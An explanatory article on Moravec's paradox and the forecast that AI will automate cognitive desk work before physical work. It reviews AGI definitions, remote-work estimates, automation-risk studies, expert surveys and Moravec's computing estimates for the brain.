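# Moravec's paradox and the forecast that cognitive work will be automated before physical work

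## Where forecasts draw the line between cognitive and physical work

Many people who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to automate work done on a computer before work done with the hands. They expect software to draft contracts and write programs as well as people do before any robot can clean an ordinary house. This expectation owes much to an observation now called Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers had reached adult level at some reasoning tasks long before they could match a small child at perception and movement.

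Whether the forecast is right depends mostly on facts about data, machines and costs, but also on which jobs count as cognitive and which as physical. Forecasters do not all classify jobs the same way.

Cognitive work is work whose inputs and outputs are information, so that in principle someone could do it through a computer. Reconciling accounts and debugging code are examples. Physical work requires a body or machine to sense and move things at a particular place. It usually calls for sensorimotor skill, the ability to perceive surroundings and control movement in response, as in walking or grasping. But a conveyor belt moves things without perceiving anything, and most industrial robots perceive little more. The research organisation Epoch AI leaves the large majority of industrial robots in use out of its survey of what autonomous robots can do, because they follow scripts or a human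 operator. The forecast is that physical work requiring sensorimotor skill in unpredictable places will be automated last. It is therefore compatible with two centuries of machines taking over physical work.

These definitions are hard to apply to a long list of real jobs, so forecasters use a practical test, which is whether a person could do the job from home. Matthew Barnett, in an essay for Epoch AI, defines remote work as work that a person can perform entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. The reasoning is that if a person can do the whole job remotely, it doesn't require a physical presence on site, so software could in principle do it.

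A few technical terms come up constantly in arguments about the order. Training data are the examples from which an AI model learns: text, code, images, or recordings of a robot's movements. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that the learning takes. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single addition or multiplication, and the largest language models have taken more than 10^25. (FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a computer, and people mix the two up all the time.)

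In robotics, training produces a policy, a function that turns what the robot senses at a given moment, such as camera images and joint angles, into the next movement command, usually many times a second. In teleoperation, a human controls a robot from a distance. This gets work done and also produces training data, because engineers can record what the operator saw and did. According to a roboticist writing in IEEE Spectrum, the operator usually either moves one copy of the robot by hand while a second copy follows, or uses a virtual-reality headset. Engineers hope such recordings will lead to transfer, a robot's ability to handle objects, places or tasks that were not in its training data. For example, a policy transfers badly if it can fold the laboratory's shirts but not a stranger's laundry.

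### What the milestones ask of a body

Most forecasts predict when a milestone will be reached, and the best-known milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI as capable as a person at every kind of task. Definitions differ on whether that includes physical tasks.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company has since moved its emphasis away from AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), but the charter's definition remains a common reference point. The definition doesn't mention bodies. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) consider whether it might imply robotics and conclude that it probably doesn't, since OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. This inference is weak because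 the charter was written three years before the closure.

One of the six principles behind Morris and colleagues' definition of AGI is to focus on "Cognitive and Metacognitive, but not Physical, Tasks", where metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help. They grant that physical ability makes a system more general, and that a system may need experience of the physical world to succeed at some cognitive tasks, but they don't make physical ability a requirement. They also remark that physical capabilities seem to lag behind the rest. Because the definition leaves out physical tasks, an early forecast date for AGI does not indicate when robots will arrive, so it is not enough to establish the order of automation.

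Google DeepMind has kept to this usage: Google (2025) describes AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also excludes motor skills and tactile sensing, on the ground that the aim is to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". (Actuators are the motors and other parts that make a robot move.)

That ground is weaker than it looks, because a robot may be clumsy even with good hands if its control policy is poor, and the policy is software. Cognitive scientists have long studied the control of movement as something the brain does. Accordingly, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, lists motor control, "the ability to control a body or robotic actuators", among the cognitive abilities that a generally intelligent system should exhibit, alongside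 producing text and operating a computer. It mentions that touch is useful for cooking or manufacturing but doesn't cover it in detail. The company's 2023 paper excludes physical tasks from AGI, while its 2026 taxonomy includes part of what they require, although Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg co-wrote both. The two documents have different purposes, and they can be reconciled if controlling a body is a mental ability but doing a physical job takes something more. Still, psychologists use "cognitive" more broadly than forecasters do when they write about "cognitive work", and the forecasters' sense is the relevant one here.

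Other milestones do include physical work. Morris and colleagues discuss a test by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which requires an AI to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. AI Impacts, an organisation that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks them when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can accomplish "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which includes physical tasks such as plumbing. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute, which polls a panel of experts on AI, restricts its AGI question to "mainly non-physical" occupations, though the system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every one of them.

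The forecasting site Metaculus has one question of each kind. People often quote both as dates for AGI. The easier one, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), used to run under the grander title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It asks for a single system that can:

- pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human) of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize;
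- score at least 90% on a set of puzzles about what the pronouns in a sentence refer to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen, and explore all 24 rooms, within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The video game requires perception and timing, but no physical action beyond operating the controls. The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), includes a robotic task in which the system must assemble a detailed model car, given suitable actuators and written instructions. Forecasters expect this milestone several years after the weak one. The gap cannot be attributed to robotics alone, because the harder question is also more demanding in other ways. For example, the criteria copied in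 Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that mirrors the question, include a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose the machine.

### How many jobs people can do from home

The usual source for the size of the two kinds of work is Dingel and Neiman (2020), *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, an economics paper from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. It uses O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes nearly 1,000 occupations in detail. Two of the database's surveys ask workers what their jobs involve. From the answers, Dingel and Neiman chose fifteen conditions, any one of which disqualifies an occupation. For example, an occupation is disqualified if its workers spend most of their time walking or running, if most of them are outdoors every day, if handling and moving objects is very important,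 or if the average respondent uses email less than once a month. An occupation that meets none of the fifteen conditions counts as one that people can do entirely from home. Dingel and Neiman then combined these classifications with official figures for employment and pay.

The result was 37% of US jobs. These jobs pay better than the rest, so they account for about 46% of wages, assuming that all occupations work the same hours. The share is 100% for computer and mathematical jobs, 97% for legal jobs, 3% for transport jobs and zero for construction jobs. Poorer countries have less of this work. The same method gives under 25% of jobs in Mexico and Turkey and more than 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom, though it assumes that an occupation involves the same activities everywhere as in the United States.

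Dingel and Neiman call their figure an upper bound because their criteria exclude jobs that clearly can't be done from home but ignore many things that would make remote work difficult. Teaching is the largest doubtful case. Their method classifies 98% of America's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, which seemed sensible in the spring of 2020, when so many schools were teaching online. Reclassifying those teachers would lower the total by about six percentage points. Barnett classified individual tasks instead of whole occupations and found that 34% of tasks could be done remotely.

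An AI that outperformed people at every job that passes the test, and at nothing else, would cover work worth at most 46% of US wages. If wages measure economic value, that falls short of the "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter. To meet the charter's definition, the AI would also have to outperform people at some physical jobs or at many of the cognitive tasks within them. Anyone who says AI will meet the definition without robots is therefore counting on those cognitive tasks or using another measure of value.

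### Hard cases

Dingel and Neiman also went through the occupations by hand, each judging separately whether people could do the job at home. They agreed with each other in about 85% of cases, and their judgements correlated well with the survey method. Where the results differed, the survey method produced some odd classifications, such as counting childcare workers and couriers as able to work from home but travel agents and telephone operators as unable to.

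One likely reason for the exclusions is that "working directly with the public" is among the fifteen disqualifying conditions. It is the only condition that disqualifies occupations with nearly 9% of US employment. Asking about contact with the public made sense in a pandemic, but it has much less to do with whether a job needs a body, since much of that contact happens by phone. Anyone who uses the 37% to measure what AI could do without robots also adopts these ill-fitting exclusions.

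Surgery as an occupation fails the test for cognitive work, as it should, but classifying the whole job this way overlooks cognitive tasks such as reading scans and deciding whether to operate. Some operations are also done through robotic systems. The surgeon sits at a console, watches a camera image and moves a pair of handles, and robotic arms copy the motion inside the patient. In a sense, the surgeon then receives and sends only information, but the operation is still physical work.

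Dingel and Neiman's remote-work test classifies pharmacists badly. Only 5% of jobs among healthcare practitioners, the group that includes pharmacists, pass it. But the skilled part of a pharmacist's work is checking doses and interactions and advising patients, which mostly involves handling information. The physical part is largely picking packages off shelves, which dispensing machines can do by following a script. A pharmacist's job might well count as "mainly non-physical" for the Forecasting Research Institute and still fail the remote-work test, so two forecasters who both say "desk work first" could disagree about whether that includes pharmacists.

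Laboratory scientists are even harder to classify, because the two halves of their job depend on each other. Dingel and Neiman's method classifies 54% of jobs in the life, physical and social sciences as doable from home, but they classify only 36% that way by their own judgement. The group includes economists, who need only a computer, and cell biologists, who need a laboratory. A biologist can plan an experiment and analyse the results from home, but between those steps someone has to run it in the laboratory, so either classification misdescribes about half of her work.

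Taxi driving is physical work by any definition, so classifying it that way is correct, but people draw the wrong conclusions from the label. A driver's hands and feet do little beyond steering, accelerating and braking, and a computer can do all three by sending signals to a mass-produced car, without having to grasp anything. The remaining work is perception and quick reaction, and Burnell and colleagues use the self-driving car as their example of a system that has to be fast as well as correct. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several cities, while people still do most office jobs. Physical work evidently varies widely in difficulty, and the easiest of it may be automated before much cognitive work.

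The two standard versions of the test conflict when a worker teleoperates a robot from home, for example using a headset to stack shelves in a warehouse in another city. By Barnett's definition she is a remote worker, since she needs only digital tools and a connection. Dingel and Neiman's conditions would probably disqualify her, because one of them is controlling machines other than computers and vehicles. The definition of physical work supports Dingel and Neiman's classification, because a machine is sensing and moving things at a particular place, wherever its operator sits.

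Few people hold such jobs, but they affect what the forecast means. If "all remote work" is taken literally, an AI that could do all of it could also do this woman's job, and so could control a robot as well as a skilled human operator can. Any physical task that a person can do through an existing robot would then be automated at the same time as the last desk job, and only tasks for which the robots' bodies are too poor, too slow or too few would come later. Forecasters who expect a gap of years between remote and physical work presumably don't mean that, so they have to count teleoperation as physical work.

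## How forecasters came to expect desk work to go first

The expectation that desk work will be automated before physical work is recent. In 2013, the most widely quoted study of automation estimated a 90% chance that a roofer's job could be automated, and a chance of under 4% for a writer's. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 thought machines would be able to fold laundry decades before they could match the best students in a mathematics competition. Most forecasters came to expect desk work to go first only once language models could write.

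Economists had earlier focused on whether work was routine, rather than whether it was cognitive or physical. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane found that computers had been taking over routine tasks in American workplaces, meaning tasks that follow rules explicit enough for a programmer to write down. Computers could replace people at both routine cognitive work, such as bookkeeping, and routine manual work, such as repetitive assembly. In non-routine cognitive work, such as legal writing and medical diagnosis, they made professionals more productive. Autor, Levy and Murnane also classed cleaning buildings and driving trucks as non-routine, but saw little scope for computers to replace or help these workers.

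On this view, bank clerks were more exposed to automation than either janitors or lawyers, because nobody could spell out the rules for recognising a chair or writing a persuasive brief. Whether a job required physical work hardly mattered.

### Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks

By 2013 that reasoning was getting harder to defend. Machine learning, in which software learns a skill from examples, had begun to reduce the need for explicit rules, and Google was testing self-driving cars on public roads. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University therefore asked instead which jobs engineers would still be unable to automate if they had all the data they wanted.

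They named three engineering bottlenecks, which Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) revisit one by one in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Perception and manipulation covers navigating cluttered places, handling irregular objects and recovering from mistakes. Creative intelligence covers producing new and valuable ideas. Social intelligence covers persuasion, negotiation and care, where a machine would have to recognise and respond to human emotion in real time.

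Frey and Osborne first worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then chose nine ratings from the O*NET database of occupations to represent the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represented perception and manipulation, while originality was one of the ratings for creativity. They trained a statistical classifier on the ratings and labels of the 70 occupations, then used it to estimate the probability that each of the study's 702 occupations was automatable. Occupations that scored above 70% employed about 47% of American workers. Frey and Osborne set no firm date for their automation, suggesting only that it might take a decade or two.

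Many clerical jobs scored high, as Autor, Levy and Murnane would have expected. In the scores that Broady and colleagues reprint, telemarketers are at 99% and brokerage clerks at 98%. But some manual jobs also scored high, including cement masons (94%), industrial truck drivers (93%), roofers (90%) and dishwashers (77%). Editors (5.5%), mathematicians (4.7%) and writers (3.8%) scored low.

Moravec's paradox was already known in 2013, and Frey and Osborne's perception and manipulation bottleneck is more or less the same idea in engineering terms. Their estimates still put a lot of manual work at high risk, partly because they expected employers to simplify jobs until a robot could do them. One of their examples was Kiva Systems, a warehouse-robot company that Amazon had bought. Kiva put bar codes on the floor so that its robots didn't have to work out where they were. The argument is fair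 for warehouses but much weaker for roofing, since a roofer's workplace changes from one job to the next.

The ratings probably caused more of the error. O*NET rates how much of an ability a job demands on a scale meant for comparing people with each other. Its scale for manual dexterity puts screwing in a light bulb at the low end and open-heart surgery near the top. That ordering is right for people, but Moravec's point was that things every person finds easy can be very hard for a machine, and a scale of this kind gives those things very low scores. A classifier that learns from such ratings will tend to treat ordinary human dexterity as no obstacle to automation, though it is most of what a dishwasher or a roofer needs.

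The hand labels were also open to dispute. Toby Walsh asked experts in AI and robotics, and non-experts, to classify the training set again for *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). The experts were more cautious than the non-experts about which occupations were at risk.

### What AI researchers expected in 2016

AI researchers expected automation to proceed in a similar order, so Frey and Osborne's order was not just a quirk of their method. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first of AI Impacts' surveys, which went out in May and June 2016 to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 answered. For each milestone, Grace and colleagues calculated the year by which respondents collectively saw a 50% chance that machines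 would match or beat people.

For truck driving that year was 2027, for retail sales 2031 and for surgery 2053. The respondents expected their own job to last longest. For the job of AI researcher, the median wait was 80 years among respondents who took their first degree in Europe, 109 years among those who took it in Asia and 124 among those who took it in North America, so the earliest date was roughly 2096. All the physical jobs, including surgery, came at least four decades before that.

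The shorter tasks in the survey show the same pattern in more detail. Respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee in 5.6 years, or early 2022. They gave 8.4 years for assembling any Lego set from the instructions with general-purpose robot hardware, and 11.8 years for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets. They expected it to be 33 years before AI could write a bestseller, 33.8 before it could match the best entrants in the Putnam competition (a notoriously difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates), and 43.4 before it could do publishable mathematical research. They expected some other cognitive work much sooner, giving about eight years each for transcribing speech, amateur-level translation and telephone banking, and 9.6 for a good high-school history essay. They thought creative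 and expert reasoning was remote, much as Frey and Osborne had.

No robot met the laundry standard by the forecast date of early 2022, or the Lego standard by the end of 2024. Essays were forecast for early 2026, but ChatGPT was writing passable ones from its release in November 2022. The Putnam forecast was 2050, but in November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, where the best human score was 90. The dates for truck drivers and shop staff are still to come, though driverless trucks already run on some routes.

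So the respondents were too optimistic about the physical tasks whose forecast dates have passed, and far too pessimistic about the hardest cognitive ones. The sample is small, with only a handful of milestones and 30 to 45 respondents for each. Still, the errors are in the direction one would expect from Moravec's paradox.

Forecasters were slow to stop expecting physical work to be automated first. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2022 paper, reports a median forecast of a 50% chance that a machine would assemble IKEA furniture within five years, but only a 30% chance of human-level translation in the same period. Only 25 people answered the furniture question and 13 the translation question.

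### Later surveys and an awkward gap

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third round of AI Impacts' survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. This round kept almost all the earlier questions, so the answers can be compared across rounds (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Respondents now gave at least a 50% chance that AI would reach certain milestones by 2028, including building a payment-processing website and fine-tuning a language model, both of which people do at a keyboard.

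The fourth AI Impacts survey came out in September 2026, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business news report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses. Together, the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That date had been 2061 in the first survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to invite.

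Although these dates cover physical tasks too, 2042 is not necessarily the date by which researchers expect robot plumbers. AI Impacts asks a different, randomly chosen group of respondents when all occupations will be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply. In the latest survey the answer was 2098, 56 years later.

The two answers are inconsistent, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and once machines can do every task, every occupation can be automated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that the gap arises because full automation needs economic deployment as well as capability. But the question asks whether machines *could* be built, and its instructions tell respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Many respondents may have ignored that. Or perhaps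 the word "occupation" made them picture actual plumbers and nurses, while "task" made them picture work done on a screen. If so, the gap would partly reflect how hard they think physical and in-person work is to automate when they are reminded of it. AI Impacts hasn't shown this, though, and Portfolio reports that the reason for the gap is unclear even to the people who ran the survey.

Smaller changes in wording also shift the forecast dates. In 2016 some respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and others gave the probability for a given year. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the regression in Grace and colleagues implies that people asked for the year predicted waits nearly 30% shorter. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the questions on tasks and occupations and recommends a range instead of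 a single year, from a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. That range is too wide to determine whether plumbers' work would be automated five years after programmers' work.

### The turn after language models

ChatGPT made the old bottlenecks to automation look much less serious, though not equally. Broady and colleagues argue that technology has eased all three since 2013. For creativity, they cite a study in which people rated ChatGPT's jokes as at least as funny as human ones. For social intelligence, they cite tests of emotional understanding on which several language models averaged 82%, compared with 56% for people. For perception and manipulation, they rely largely on individual demonstrations, such as a four-legged robot that plays badminton, which is little evidence that a robot could wash dishes in an unfamiliar kitchen.

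Frey and Osborne revised their view in 2023. Tech.co's *Remote Jobs Are the Most at Risk From AI, Experts Claim* quotes Frey as saying that "if a task can be done remotely, it can also be potentially automated". They argued that language models could now handle many social exchanges on a screen, so social intelligence protected a job only where people met in person. This nearly reverses the 2013 list, since writers and editors can work from home and roofers can't. The argument differs somewhat from Moravec's, because Frey's stated reason for thinking working in an office safer than working remotely was that people value meeting face to face, which would be true even if robots were as nimble as people.

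The other influential work of that year was *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock. They measured exposure, the share of a job's tasks that a technology could perform or greatly speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. A task scored 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes a person, 0.5 if that would need extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. They estimated that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and that about 19% had at least half. Better-paid jobs were generally more exposed, whereas Frey and Osborne had found badly paid jobs at greater risk.

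Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, averaged these scores by type of occupation in March 2026 and got 94% for computing and mathematics and 90% for office and administrative work. It also compared the scores with records of how people use Claude. About 30% of workers, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, bartenders and dishwashers, were in occupations with no measurable use. Even in computing and mathematics, the highest-scoring group, actual use covered only 33% of tasks, far below the theoretical 94%.

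People often cite exposure scores as evidence that desk work will go first, but the scores describe exposure to language models, so physical tasks come out near zero almost by construction. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a recent index of this kind, instructs the AI rater to mark a task as unexposed if more than half of the work is "inherently physical, embodied", or depends on meeting people in person. A dishwasher's score of zero therefore shows that a chatbot can't wash dishes, but not how soon a robot will. Estimating that would require a separate measure for robots, which *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) sets out to provide.

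### Checking the 2013 scores against employment

Broady and colleagues also looked at what had happened to jobs on Frey and Osborne's list. They started from a Microsoft study that used 200,000 conversations with the Copilot chatbot to score occupations by how much of their work it could usefully assist. They took the 40 highest-scoring and 40 lowest-scoring occupations, and could match 70 of them to the 2013 probabilities. Between 2019 and 2024, average employment fell by 3% in the high-risk occupations and by 6% in the moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8% in the low-risk ones.

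These averages seem to give the 2013 scores modest support, but a single small occupation can shift them because every occupation counts equally, whatever its size. One of the 36 high-risk occupations, modelling, grew by 131%. Without it, the high-risk average would be about −6%, the same as for the moderate group.

The figures also don't settle whether desk or manual work is going first, because the result depends on whether one averages occupations or adds up workers. Among the high-risk occupations, those where Copilot was most useful shrank by about 11% on average, excluding professional models, and telemarketers fell by 51%. The others, nearly all manual, shrank by about 3% on average, though employment of roofers rose by 5%. These averages fit the forecast that desk work will go first, but total employment across all the matched occupations shows the opposite pattern. It rose by about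 4% where Copilot was most useful and fell by about 1% where it was least useful. The pandemic also falls in the middle of the period, and ChatGPT was available for only the last two years of it. Broady and colleagues do not claim that AI or automation caused any of the changes.

Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release. It did find that people aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, though this result is barely statistically significant. Opinion therefore shifted after 2022 much more because of what language models can do than because of any visible loss of desk jobs.

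### What the current dates can and can't show

Forecasters now publish dates for both kinds of milestone. The two Metaculus dates are the crowd's medians from its question list in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute polled its experts in April and May and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Forecast | What has to happen | Does it include physical work? | 50% date |
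|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes tests of conversation, language, mathematics and a video game | No | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | One system passes harder tests and assembles a model car | Yes, one task | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, all tasks | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Yes | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
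| AI Impacts, all occupations | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | Yes | 2098 |

Some forecasters who consider only cognitive work give much earlier dates than the Institute's experts. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2034. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz sees a substantial chance in 2027 of AI that can fully automate AI research or even do all digital tasks. He puts the chance of automated AI research by then at under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's forecasters do. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge language models' performance on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. They project that if recent trends persist, models will reach success rates of 88% to 97%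 on most such tasks by 2030, though only at a minimally sufficient quality.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks the fastest of these forecasts rely too much on tidy benchmark tasks. He cites internal figures from OpenAI and Google in which AI handles far shorter stretches of real work than the benchmarks suggest. If he is right, desk work will take longer to automate than the fast forecasters expect. But it could still be automated before physical work, because messy real conditions hinder robots at least as much.

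The gap of about four years between the two Metaculus dates may not all be due to robotics, because the harder question also requires a two-hour Turing test, expert-level exam answers and programming, which could cause delay too. A single system has to meet every condition, so the slowest one sets the date. Suppose forecasters expected the weak milestone in 2028, the hard Turing test in 2032 and the model car in 2031. The gap would be four years, and robotics would have contributed none of it. If they expected the Turing test in 2029 and the car in 2032, robotics would account for three of the four years.

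The earlier date may be too late for reasons unrelated to ability. The easier question uses the Turing test from the Loebner Prize, which last ran in 2019, so part of the wait may be for someone to stage a suitable test. If so, the gap between the two dates is too small. Building one model car from instructions is also a narrow sample of physical work, since a robot could do it and still be useless on a building site.

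Two forecasts in the table also seem to contradict each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 for non-physical work alone, while AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042 for all tasks, including physical ones. A machine that can do every task can do the non-physical ones, so a person applying a single standard could not consistently give both dates.

But these forecasts come from different people and use different standards. The Institute's experts were forecasting AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, while AI Impacts' respondents were forecasting AI that only has to work better and more cheaply than human workers. The Institute's date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Taken at face value, these figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so the experts' unconditional 50% date would be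 later still. The timing of the surveys doesn't explain the difference, because AI improved a great deal in the more than a year between them, and the Institute's experts, who answered second, still gave the later date.

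## What Moravec observed and calculated

The sentence people now quote as Moravec's paradox comes from his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. He had already made a similar claim in *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1983), which mostly describes a robot he had spent much of the 1970s trying to get across a room. There he called perception and common sense "fundamentally much harder" than intellectual skills and attributed the difference to evolution.

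### The Cart and the planners

The Stanford Cart was a small wheeled platform with a television camera and a radio link to a mainframe computer. At each stop the camera slid along a 52-centimetre track and took nine pictures. Moravec's program picked about 30 distinctive patches in the middle picture, such as high-contrast corners, and searched for the same patches in the other eight. Near objects shift more than distant ones when a camera moves sideways, so the program could calculate distances from the shifts. It then planned a route around everything it had located, drove the Cart about three-quarters of a metre, and started again.

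Each of these steps took 10 to 15 minutes, so a 20-metre course with a few obstacles took about five hours. *Stanford Cart* (Earnest, 2012) reports that the robot crossed a room full of chairs this way in 1979. Other runs went worse. The program never missed a chair, but about half the time it missed obstacles that Moravec had made out of clean white cardboard, because blank surfaces offered no patches to match. Outdoors, the program used the edges of shadows as landmarks, but it was so slow that the shadows moved by up to half a metre between steps. The program's estimate of the Cart's position drifted badly, and after a restart the Cart drove into a cardboard icosahedron.

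Programs that didn't have to see did much better than those that did. In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec (1984) recalled that the first AI programs played games and proved theorems nearly as well as people, in narrow domains, almost at the first attempt. When researchers attached cameras and mechanical arms to more powerful computers running longer programs, these systems could sometimes, with luck, find a block on a table and grab it.

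Shakey, a robot that the research institute SRI built around 1970, combined both kinds of program. Its planner, STRIPS, assembled plans from simple actions, each with preconditions and effects. To get a block off a platform, for example, the robot had to find a wedge, push it against the platform, drive up it and push the block off. STRIPS could also revise a plan when something unexpected happened, and Moravec still considered it unmatched in 1984. But Shakey's vision program took about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene with clean walls, and the robot only ever carried out the plan in pieces.

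The contrast lasted into the next decade. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) pointed out that two desk-sized computers from Carnegie Mellon University could play chess at the level of the world's top 100 players if someone typed in the moves. A robot that could find and move the pieces would have been complicated and unreliable.

### Minsky and Brooks

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave a different version in *The Society of Mind* (1986), writing that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". That would help explain why nobody could write down rules for many of the tasks that Autor, Levy and Murnane later called non-routine. If Minsky was right about the cause, such tasks should become less difficult to automate once machines learn from examples.

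Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, focused more on research methods. He complained that the field had defined intelligence as whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging, such as chess and calculus, and had ignored what a four-year-old does easily, such as telling a coffee cup from a chair. So in the 1980s he set out to build robots with "No cognition. Just sensing and action", and to work up from there.

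Moravec agreed with the strategy, and in his 1983 paper he called a responsive mobile machine the surest way to approach general intelligence. That view has held up badly so far, since the most general AI systems to date are language models, which learned mostly from text and without needing to move around.

### The retina calculation

Moravec thought robots were bad at seeing mainly because their computers were far too slow. This view was unpopular. His doctoral adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

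To work out how much computing a brain does, Moravec started with the retina, because it does a job that roboticists had also programmed. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, a paper he had finished the previous December, gives the steps. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes

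1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size, matching all of it takes 100,000 × 1,000 = 100 million MIPS, which is 100 trillion instructions per second.

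Moravec also scaled by weight in his essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. He assigned 50,000 MIPS to each gram of neural tissue, which comes to 75 million MIPS for a 1,500-gram brain, and rounded this up to almost 100 million.

*Mind Children* had used the same estimate of a billion operations per second for the retina but a smaller one for the whole brain, 10 trillion. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explains that the book scaled from retina to brain by number of neurons, and that he switched to scaling by volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The older figure is hard to reproduce, because the neuron counts he used in 1997, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, give a ratio of 1,000 and a total of only 1 trillion.

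The step from retina to brain is the weakest part of the argument, however Moravec made it. The journal that published the 1997 paper also printed replies, and in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is a thin, highly optimised sheet, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. Sandberg thought that scaling by neurons showed Moravec's estimate to be too small, though Sandberg's own neuron counts imply that the estimate was 10 to 100 times too large. He also made a separate estimate from the number of signals passing between groups of neurons in the cortex, which was 100 times larger than Moravec's. Moravec replied that volume was the better guide, because one large neuron could evolve as easily as two small ones, and admitted that his estimate might be too high or too low.

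These uncertainties have a limited effect on the date because the price of computing was falling so quickly. When the price halves every year, a hundredfold error moves the date by about seven years.

### When the robots were supposed to catch up

*Mind Children* predicted that a $10,000 computer would match the brain by about 2020 or 2030. By 1997 Moravec had raised his estimate of the computing power needed tenfold and lowered the computer's assumed price to $1,000, but the price of computing had also been falling faster, so the date hardly moved. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, put personal computers of the time at just over 100 MIPS, so their speed had to increase a millionfold, or double 20 times. Doubling every year would have taken them to 100 million MIPS in 2017, and doubling every 18 months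 would do so in 2027.

Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. By the mid-2020s, a graphics card made for video games could do about 100 trillion operations per second and listed at around $2,000, or roughly $1,000 in 1997 money. The comparison slightly overstates his accuracy, because a graphics card reaches that speed only when it performs the same operation on many numbers at once, whereas his MIPS measured general-purpose computing.

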